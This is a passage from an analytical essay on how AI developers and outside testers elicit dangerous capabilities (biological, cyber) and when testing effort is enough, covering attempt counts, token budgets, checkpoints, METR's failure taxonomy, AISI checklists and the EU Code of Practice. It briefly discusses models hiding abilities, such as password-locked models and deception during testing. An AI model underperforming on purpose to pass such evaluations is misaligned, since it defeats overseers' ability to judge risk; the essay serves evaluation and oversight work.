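By the same arithmetic, a tester can conclude only so much from a few failures. If a model fails four times in four attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate fails four times in a row about 5% of the time. After ten failures in ten attempts, the rate could still be up to 26%. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had run one of its RE-Bench tasks only four times, although the scores varied a lot between runs. RE-Bench gives partial scores, so the 53% figure doesn't apply to it directly, but an average of four such runs is still very uncertain.

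Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It expected that somebody could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate until it succeeded much more often, which is a good reason to allow many attempts. Even under this rule, a model with exactly a 10% chance of success on each try would fail the task about a third of the time.

By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was using averages for its software tasks. It selected 42 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, and required an average success rate above 50%. The model passed 9.65 tasks on average, or 23%. AI Lab Watch says Anthropic gives its models only one attempt at such tasks. Anthropic ran 20 attempts here, but it reported the average, which reflects how well the model does in a single attempt.

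That average doesn't show how many of the tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve if given ten attempts at each. If it always solved the same nine or ten tasks and never any others, its score would stay at about 23%. If it had a 23% chance on every task, it would solve about 93% of them. The real figure is somewhere in between, and under the old rule it might have been above the 50% line. Anthropic had the results of 20 attempts, so it could have reported how many of the 42 tasks the model solved at least once.

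Using the average can be defended. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could *reliably* do a junior engineer's work, and an engineer who gets one job in ten right isn't much use. Similarly, METR says that AI research may require a high success rate. When METR required 80% success instead of 50%, none of the models it compared in early 2025 could do tasks that take a person more than 20 minutes. Stein-Perlman also says that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about single attempts.

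Still, Anthropic's old argument answers most of this. A success rate can rise quickly once somebody works on improving it, and a threshold for dangerous capability should allow for that. Programmers can also often run the code to tell which of ten attempts worked. Where nobody can tell, keeping the best attempt overstates the model's ability. METR left one RE-Bench task out of its DeepSeek tests because models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers, and keeping the best of many runs rewarded that luck.

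In the same system card, Anthropic reports up to 30 tries at each hacking challenge and says it used the best of several answers in its biology tests. It doesn't explain why it treated the software tasks differently.

### What more attempts can't find

More attempts measure p for only one combination of model, prompt and tools, as with the 59 failures in a faulty scaffold. If p is zero because the model lacks a tool it needs, pass@k is zero for every k.

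In Glazunov and Brand's tests, twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score from 0.02 to 0.20, while one attempt with Naptime scored 0.71. With Meta's prompt, the model's successes earned only half marks, which it got when its answer happened to be the right length. The researchers therefore expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however often the model tried. A tester who saw this might have thought 0.50 was the model's limit.

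Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a less exact example. The model failed all 30 attempts at each of four challenges that involved attacking several connected machines. Anthropic also tested it on three larger simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, this time with a scaffold called Incalmo that handled the low-level hacking steps. With only five attempts at each, the model stole all the target data in two of the three.

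The networks were different, so the scaffold may not explain the whole contrast. Anthropic also pointed out that Incalmo didn't yet work outside these scenarios and that the results didn't indicate immediate harm. Both points are reasonable, but a criminal group could presumably build a similar scaffold for the networks it wanted to attack. Anyone who had seen only the 30 failed attempts at each of the smaller challenges would have thought the model much less capable. A developer that reports 30 attempts has therefore addressed the objection that the model was unlucky, but not that it had the wrong tools.

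### What Anthropic admitted

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) or a choice among several answers (best-of-N), but said it believed the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. The admission surprised Stein-Perlman, who had been keeping a table of how companies test their models. He had recorded Anthropic as using chain-of-thought prompting, which he had inferred from its policy, its published test report and conversations with its staff. He corrected the table and said he didn't believe the claim of low risk.

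A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team then replied that the published claim needed to be more precise. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that better elicitation was unlikely to push the models over the thresholds because they were so far below them.

A reader of Anthropic's review would have thought the scores were roughly right, but the employee said they were significantly too low and that this didn't matter for the decision. The employee's claim is easier to defend, and Anthropic should have put it in the review. Readers would then have known to treat the scores as evidence about whether the models had crossed a threshold, not as a measure of what the models could do.

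### How far away is far enough

Stein-Perlman largely accepts the employee's reply. He agrees that better elicitation probably wouldn't have pushed Anthropic's models over a threshold in that round of tests. More generally, he thinks weak elicitation is fine if the developer will be testing properly by the time a model becomes dangerous. Thorough elicitation on a model nowhere near a threshold takes a lot of work and may reveal little.

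For the reply to work, though, the developer has to know how large the distance is. If S is the measured score, G the elicitation gap and T the alarm level, a low score rules out danger only if

S + G < T

Testers measure a model's score and choose the alarm level, but they can't know how much fuller elicitation would raise the score unless they have tried it on this model or one very like it. In Meta's buffer-overflow test, GPT-4 Turbo's measured score was 0.05, and fuller elicitation raised it by 0.95 to the top of the scale, so no alarm level would have been far enough above the measured score to allow for the gain.

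The techniques that Anthropic left out can also have large effects. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone was worth more on many tests than the sixfold safety buffer Anthropic had at the time. That estimate came from other models and from tests of ordinary skills, so Anthropic hadn't necessarily used up its buffer. But the scores alone could not have shown that its models were far from having dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would have needed other evidence, such as experts' judgement of how the models failed.

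Stein-Perlman thinks that fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can improve a model's performance so much that a developer more or less has to use them. It can then leave a buffer for what more refined techniques might add, though he warns that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict.

Anthropic corrected the two omissions, at least in biology. It reports using best-of-N and extended reasoning in all its biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. By then the distance had also shrunk. The model scored 69.7% on a set of tasks that approximate the steps for acquiring a virus. Anthropic would have considered its stronger safeguards unnecessary below 50% and necessary above 80%, so the result was inconclusive.

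In another biology test, people had 12 hours to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic's employees averaged 57% with the model and 27% without it, a ratio of about 2.1. The company had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable. These employees would have reached that limit if they had averaged about 76% with the model, and one of them scored 91%. The participants got no particular help with using the tools, so practised users might have done better. But even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail, and better use of the model might not have removed them.

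The result was also close in a software test that involved finding near-duplicate entries in a file. Anthropic's alarm level was success in 20% of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 out of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the alarm level "but close to it". A model with a true success rate of 20% would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time, so chance alone could explain why the model stayed below the alarm level, whether or not a better prompt would have helped.

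Anthropic concluded that the model was still "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 a few months later. If one new model can reach the thresholds, better elicitation might get the current model there too, so the reply from 2024 is no longer enough.

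Google DeepMind faced similar criticism over its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. For security reasons, the model had no internet access during the hacking challenges. Stein-Perlman expected it to do much better with a better scaffold and more tools. He had no results from such a setup to support this, but the company had published too little about its elicitation to rebut him.

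For biological weapons, most of the leading developers have since stopped claiming that their models are far from the first threshold. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make such weapons. For a company that says this and applies the safeguards, good elicitation matters mainly at the next threshold. On the virus-shell task in OpenAI's tests for the Critical level, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, close to the alarm level of 0.600. The result can rule something out only if better elicitation would have added less than 0.072 to the score, so the testers can't answer the charge of weak elicitation by pointing to a wide margin.

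### Disagreements in 2026

The comparisons that AI Lab Watch cites involve models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since improved some of their methods. The 2026 disagreements between developers and outside testers are less clearly cases of under-elicitation. OpenAI and Sequitur Research may have measured different biology skills in GPT-6.2 Astra, and in the hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI got more out of the model than the outside firm Irregular did. Neither comparison keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the elicitation, which Glazunov and Brand came close to doing.

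Some of the outside criticism is now about the developers' reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of Anthropic's Risk Report from February 2026, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR raises two objections that a better scaffold would not answer. It cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one at issue, and it argues that Anthropic overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

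## The criticism that testing stopped too soon

A good scaffold helps little if the tester has to stop before the model can benefit from it. A developer's own test can end too soon because its staff have only a few days or each attempt runs out of tokens. The company may also test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, and then release a later, more capable version.

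### Days instead of months

METR published resources for evaluators in 2024, which it called an early working draft. It hoped that a small team could complete the recommended elicitation "within a month" if the team was already set up and had run such tests before, though this was an estimate. METR explained that the work is slow because testers have to find out why the model failed, correct whatever is easy to correct and run the task again. More computers shorten the runs, but people still have to work out what caused the failures.

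In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3 for days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, and that one of them called this reckless. All three articles repeat the same Financial Times report, which relied largely on unnamed people, so they aren't independent evidence. Some of the complaints may concern outside testers, whose access OpenAI controls.

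The drop from six months to a few days probably exaggerates how much elicitation was lost. OpenAI had far fewer ready-made tests when it began work on GPT-4, and presumably spent part of the six months creating them. The more specific complaint is about fine-tuning. OpenAI had promised specialized tests for misuse such as making biological weapons. These tests need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task but no such result for its newer models. It is hard to collect the data, train the model and then test it within a week.

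OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The company also pointed out that no agreed standard for fine-tuning existed. When another journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the new Preparedness Framework, which sets no minimum testing time.

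Automation is a good answer for question sets, which a company can run on a new model within days, but a weaker one for elicitation, because methods that worked on the last model may not suit the next. A few months later, OpenAI did find time for thorough fine-tuning when it tested gpt-oss before releasing the weights. This suggests that the company could do such work when it thought the risk justified the effort.

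Since then, developers have published little about how many days they allow for testing. Anthropic's 2025 target of about a month for a full assessment matched METR's estimate, but the company dropped the target in 2026. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies now invest in tests they can use throughout development, instead of relying only on a final assessment before launch. If so, the days between the end of training and the release are a poor measure of the total effort, although testers do the early work on early checkpoints rather than the finished model.

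### From three months to six

Anthropic faced a similar problem because of how often it had to test. Its 2023 policy implied that each round of evaluations had to finish within three months of the end of the previous one. If a round took a month, the team would have two months between rounds to build better tests. A tester who found a promising scaffold in week eleven would have to leave it out or miss the deadline. The team faced that choice in a round that it finished three days late.

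Anthropic's reason for moving to six months, that the shorter interval favored frequency over depth, therefore looks sound for thorough assessments. The drawback is that more can change in six months. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could do would grow by about 56% in three months and about 140% in six. A company that trained a much larger model would reach the fourfold compute trigger sooner, so the six-month limit mattered most for a model whose training had finished while outsiders kept improving their scaffolds.

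Critics also noticed that the new deadline was for starting a full assessment. With the month allowed for the work, about seven months could pass between one set of results and the next. The gap could be longer, because the preliminary check had no deadline. Anthropic's argument about depth doesn't justify leaving one out, since a preliminary check takes little time away from better methods.

The July 2026 policy sets deadlines for reports instead of tests. Anthropic says it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to produce this analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If its testers are slow to recognize the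 danger, the deadline comes later.

### How a token limit changes the answer

A team with plenty of time can still stop each attempt too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and Irregular ran their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model takes an action and sees the result. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets and tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake.

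In these tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a straight line on a logarithmic scale joins those two points, the success rate with t million tokens is

success rate = 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(t/2)

Suppose the developer's alarm level is 20%. The same model, with the same prompt and tools, then gives these results:

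| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **2 million** | 5% | Far below the alarm level |
| **5 million** | 12% | Below |
| **10 million** | 17.5% | Just below |
| **20 million** | 23% | Above |
| **50 million** | 30% | Well above |

The model crosses the alarm level at about 14 million tokens. A developer who stopped testing at 2 million would think the model was comfortably below that level.

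Testers can get the results for every row from one experiment. They run each attempt to the largest budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, which also gives the result for every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves this way. They treat a curve as nearly flat if, at the end of the test, the success rate is rising by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The curve in the example rises by about 18 points. A developer who stopped at 10 million tokens and reported only the 17.5% success rate would seem to have ruled out the danger, but publishing the curve would show that the model was about to cross the threshold.

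Whether usual budgets are too small depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that other evaluators typically publish with their own larger ones:

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
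| **TerminalBench** (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because evaluators already use generous budgets for them, and the larger budgets were less than double the usual ones. The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, part of the gain came from extra guesses. The models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't.

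The hacking results are more worrying for a developer. All ten models AISI tested on its 71 separate hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget gave only a lower bound on the models' abilities.

A critic who shows only that a model often ran out of tokens hasn't shown that a higher limit would have helped. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, but a substantially larger budget made almost no difference to its success rate. The gains slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens, and most of the later tokens apparently went on attempts that were already lost. The experiments went up to only 5 million tokens, so they don't rule out late successes like those AISI found between 10 million and 50 million.

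A developer also can't always make up for short attempts by running more of them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts using the same total number of tokens. On TerminalBench, the ten short attempts did better on average only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6, one long attempt still did better at 10 million. On tasks like these, a developer that reports ten attempts of a million tokens each may have tested its newest model less well than one that reports a single attempt of ten million.

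Cost is a weak reason to set a small token budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,600. A large developer can easily afford that, although the bill grows with the number of models and tests.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high because few attempts succeed, then falls, then rises again as failed attempts use more tokens. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point to avoid overspending. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it could mislead a developer who uses it to decide when to stop testing. In the example above, if most attempts use their whole budget, the cost per success is lowest at just under 3 million tokens, where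 the model succeeds less than 8% of the time. A criminal trying to save money might stop there, but a state that wanted to get into one particular network would keep spending.

Readers often can't tell where the evaluators stopped. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources, including system cards and leaderboards, for results on their five non-cyber benchmarks, and 42 didn't state a token limit. This suggests that leaving out the limit is common, but most of these results concern ordinary skills, so the figure doesn't measure how well companies report their dangerous-capability tests.

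### When the released model is a later checkpoint

The results of even a long, well-funded test apply only to the checkpoint the testers had. The clearest example is AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. It could not finish AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial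 systems.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimates can change when an existing model is updated, as well as when a new one is released. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, partners also received the newer checkpoint, so the April results no longer described the model they were using.

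Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the success rate doubled. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level, and with 6 in 10 it could be from 26% to 88%. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. AISI reported that a typical attempt by a later model on another simulated network cost $168 in tokens. At that price, all 84 attempts would cost about $14,000.

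Some other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. It did better on Cooling Tower, and its average progress on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, with many but not all of the steps completed. The earlier checkpoint was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

For a developer trying to rule out a capability, the change on Cooling Tower matters more than the rise from three successes to six. The three successes in April had already shown that Mythos Preview could attack a small, undefended company network. Someone could have taken its April failure on Cooling Tower as evidence that it was unable to finish that attack, and a month later that conclusion would have been wrong. AISI's networks have no active defenders, so neither result shows that the model could break into a well-protected company.

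Developers promise less re-testing than these results would justify. The Financial Times reported complaints that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. Outsource Accelerator quoted a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called this "bad practice". OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

According to *Scope of testing*, a section of OpenAI's system card for o1, the company tested a near-final checkpoint and then trained the model further to follow instructions and answer formats better. It ran many of its ordinary safety tests on a release version, but for dangerous capabilities it decided that the earlier results still applied, because the changes were incremental and the base model was the same.

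That is plausible for a small change, and repeating weeks of expert tests after every adjustment would be wasteful. But an unchanged base model is weak evidence that capability hasn't changed. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 greatly raised its score on METR's tasks, although that gain came from all the training after the base model, not just a final adjustment. Better instruction-following can also help a model use tools and submit answers correctly, and models often fail tests because they do these things wrong. OpenAI could have repeated its automated capability tests on the final version and called the experts back only if the scores changed.

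Anthropic's July 2026 policy doesn't specify which checkpoint the testers must use. The policy commits Anthropic to a separate analysis only when a newly released model is "significantly more capable". It isn't clear whether an improvement like the one between the two Mythos checkpoints would qualify.

Giving testers more days can make the checkpoint problem worse. If they start a month before the release, the company may keep training the model while they work. If they wait for the final version, the company has to delay the release or rush the tests. Testing throughout development, as Kumari describes, reduces the rush in the last week, but testers still have to check the final version.

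In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, at first 10 and perhaps eventually 90. The wait would come before use inside the company as well as public release, and would apply to model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete it.

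The proposal would allow training to continue during the wait, partly because a ban would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The ten-day wait is only a third of the time METR thought an experienced team might need, and a developer could let it pass without doing much elicitation.

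## Rules proposed for deciding when the effort is enough

A waiting period for each checkpoint, such as the one annawang proposes, gives testers time but doesn't define how much effort is enough. Under METR's more detailed 2024 elicitation guidelines, testers stop when the model's remaining failures no longer look easy to fix, however many days or attempts that takes. The aim is to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without doing all of it.

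### METR's procedure

Testers start with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, then putting it in the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, run commands and read the output, and manage tasks too long for its memory. METR adds a check that a new model should not be noticeably worse than older ones at basics such as using its tools in the right format. A company with several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds has to use whichever performs best.

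The testers then divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. On the development set, they run the model, work out what went wrong, improve the setup and run it again. They keep the test set for the final score, because a scaffold adjusted to particular tasks may do well only on those.

While they practise, the testers sort the model's failures by how easily somebody could fix them.

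| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spurious** | A small fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| **Real** | Nobody knows an obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure, after a good-faith attempt to fix such failures on the development set |
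| **Tradeoff** | A fix is easy for this task but may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it in the development set and count whatever remains as a failure |

To tell a spurious failure from a real one, METR asks whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps making it in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard a task is, the failure is spurious, because a little training could correct the habit. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it needs, its judgement is poor and the failure is real. METR treats missing knowledge similarly. The failure is spurious if adding the same sentence to every prompt, such as one giving today's date, would help across tasks, but real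 if the model needs a different hint for each task.

Testers may move on from the development set once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important causes. This prevents a developer from fixing one bug and declaring the work finished, but still lets testers stop when a model keeps failing in new ways. The weakness is that testers decide what counts as one cause. They could count five misused commands as five causes and fix them in what might be an afternoon, while "plans badly" would count as one cause and could take weeks to improve.

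After the test, METR looks for signs that something went wrong. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, it may be guessing or the software may be crashing. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted the scaffold too closely to the development set. METR also looks at the runs that the testers excluded or repeated. If those decisions significantly lowered the total score, METR treats that as evidence that the testers gamed the test.

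METR also suggests, but does not require, trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, one trained to act less capable unless it sees a certain password. If the testers get the full score without the password, their methods can bring out a hidden ability. This check is valuable because the testers know in advance what the model can do.

Finally, the testers explain why each imperfect run fell short and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover gains from more elicitation, larger scale or the passage of time. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, and someone would compare the projected gains with what the model turned out to do. Without that follow-up, testers risk little by signing a declaration that proves wrong.

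### Eight, thirteen or sixteen networks

Suppose a developer tests a new model on the twenty practice networks from the earlier examples, with the alarm level still at ten. The model solves eight and fails twelve.

The testers read the twelve transcripts and classify five failures as spurious. The model refused two of the tasks, submitted the right file in the wrong format in two others, and failed another because the test software crashed. Three failures are tradeoffs, because the model spent all its tokens checking its work. The other four are real, because the model never understood the planted flaw.

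| What counts as a success | Networks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only tasks the model solved | 8 | 40% |
| Solved tasks and spurious failures | 13 | 65% |
| Solved tasks, spurious failures and tradeoffs | 16 | 80% |

The score as run is below the alarm level, and the other two scores are above it. The choice about tradeoffs doesn't affect the decision here, but it would if the alarm level were fifteen. Testers have to make that choice on the development set, so they can't make it after seeing which answer suits them.

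Testers could still get a convenient result by mislabelling failures. If they called four of the five spurious failures real, the score would be nine, just below the alarm level. Under the guidelines, an outsider can check the labels by reading the transcripts and the testers' explanation of each failure. Checking all twelve failures would take perhaps a day or two.

Counting every spurious failure as a success can also overestimate the model, since a model that refuses a task might have failed it anyway. A METR employee made a related point about the organisation's tests of OpenAI's o1, writing that METR used the label "spurious" broadly and that about half of the issues given that label in earlier models could be fixed with little effort. If each of the five failures had an even chance of becoming a success, the expected score would be 10.5, with about a one-in-five chance of staying below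 ten. With a score this close to the alarm level, the testers should fix the problems and rerun the tasks.

The estimate of one half is informal, but there was little other evidence about the method. In 2024, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or shown by experiment that the three kinds of failure were distinct and behaved as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". METR later classed some failures of real models, including o1, as "spurious", though some of the problems with o1 that it classed this way were hard to fix.

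METR's *Resources* also acknowledges that a limitation may be easy to fix but never show up as a specific failure that testers can label. For instance, if a model would do much better with a completely different way of organising its work, its transcripts may show only slow, ordinary progress.

### Checklists from government testers

UK AISI treats elicitation more like a laboratory experiment. Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep information about the test tasks out of the material they use to improve the setup. They report both the methods that worked and those that didn't, so colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. They also fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.

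UK AISI's summary of the checklist comes closest to a stopping rule when it uses the word "exhaust". That standard is stricter than "significant effort" if researchers work from a list of known techniques, because a reviewer can then see which ones they skipped. But it would be hard to say when researchers had exhausted the ways to build a scaffold, and the institute treats the norms for the more intuitive parts of the work as still evolving.

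The institute also uses elicitation to represent different types of attacker, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A developer could report a separate score for each type instead of having to pick one and defend the choice.

Even several scores don't show how much further work would raise them. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add. UK AISI therefore increasingly studies transcripts of the test runs as well.

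In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network brings together ten governments and their partners, and its members include the UK, the US and the EU. The document mainly covers question sets with automatic marking, and for agents it refers readers to other sources, including METR. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning the setup and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The network says that tuning on the questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

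That mistake usually makes a score too high, which is the less dangerous error when the developer wants to rule something out. If there are few tasks, avoiding it can leave too few for a precise final score. With twenty networks, only four to six would remain for the final test. If the model solved two out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 5% to 85%. Keeping twenty for the final test at the same proportions would require 67 to 100 networks. The network that proposed these percentages calls them a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more.

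The record-keeping advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more useful for judging effort. It says evaluators should write down each change to the setup, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the last ten serious attempts to improve a scaffold added nothing, that is much better evidence than a statement that the testers tried hard. If the latest change added three networks, they probably stopped too soon. The Network does not say how many fruitless attempts are enough or which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

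### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report drew on METR's guidelines and kept a similar way of sorting failures. It says testers should distinguish between easy problems, such as a bad prompt, limitations that a particular attacker might overcome in some circumstances, and fundamental limits on what the model can do. But it doesn't specify how each kind of failure should affect the score, and it leaves out the declarations and the rule about the five main causes. A developer could therefore follow its advice and report eight, thirteen or sixteen networks.

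The Frontier Model Forum judges whether effort is sufficient by what relevant attackers would realistically achieve. It says developers may be able to estimate the gains from elicitation using earlier assessments when an upgrade is modest, but may need more experiments after a large jump in capability. Using earlier assessments saves work, but the estimate will be too low if newer models benefit more from elicitation than older ones, as AISI and Irregular found with larger token budgets.

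Most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, so that people with a product to launch don't assess their own work. But the Forum sensibly advises that assessors also work closely with the engineers who train the model after its main training run, because those engineers know how to make it perform well. Some developers bring in additional reviewers to question the methods and conclusions.

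The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about preregistration, which means writing down the methods and scoring rules before a test begins. It says preregistration can stop testers from changing the criteria afterwards, but may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it. The international network calls preregistration best practice. The disagreement seems fairly easy to resolve, because testers can write a plan and then record any departures from it. METR's procedure already works somewhat like this, since testers may repair a faulty run but have to account for the repair.

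The Forum's report describes emerging practice in the industry and binds nobody.

### The European Union's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers one way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Those experts assumed that the rules for the riskiest models would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

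Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise to elicit capabilities with techniques that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary treats as beyond best practice. These techniques must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its scaffold, tools, prompts and computing time. Testers must elicit at least as much as the relevant misusers could, and must give the model scaffolds and tools like those it will have in normal use.

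The Code's comparison with misusers resembles the one in OpenAI's framework and shares some of its vagueness. The Code makes it somewhat firmer by requiring the company to develop risk scenarios first and then match its testing to the attackers in them. If a scenario involves a criminal group with six months and a computing budget, the company can't easily defend testing as if the attacker were an amateur with a chat subscription. The company can still write an undemanding scenario, although the Commission may disagree with that choice.

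The Code is more specific about resources. It says testers need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. Its example of enough time for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days, though a company could argue for fewer because this is only an example. Twenty business days is close to METR's month and about twice the couple of weeks that the Frontier Model Forum gives as the usual upper end for bottleneck tests. Under the Code, testers also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score.

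When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The European Commission doesn't set the size of the margin, but a company could calculate it from its own record. Suppose outsiders later raised the scores of its last three models by two, three and five networks. A margin of five would cover the largest of these increases. With the alarm level at ten, only a model that solved four networks or fewer would be safely below it, so the model that solved eight would not qualify.

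This is a better basis for a buffer than a single factor for all models, provided that outsiders have really tried to raise the scores. The Code also helps outsiders do this by requiring companies, after a release, to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

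The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe" to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This saves a lot of unnecessary work on small models, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The older model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment either, if it was on the market before the Code came out and nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable.

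For each main risk, companies must define at least one measurable level of danger that the model has not reached, so even those that apply strong safeguards must still rule out a higher level.

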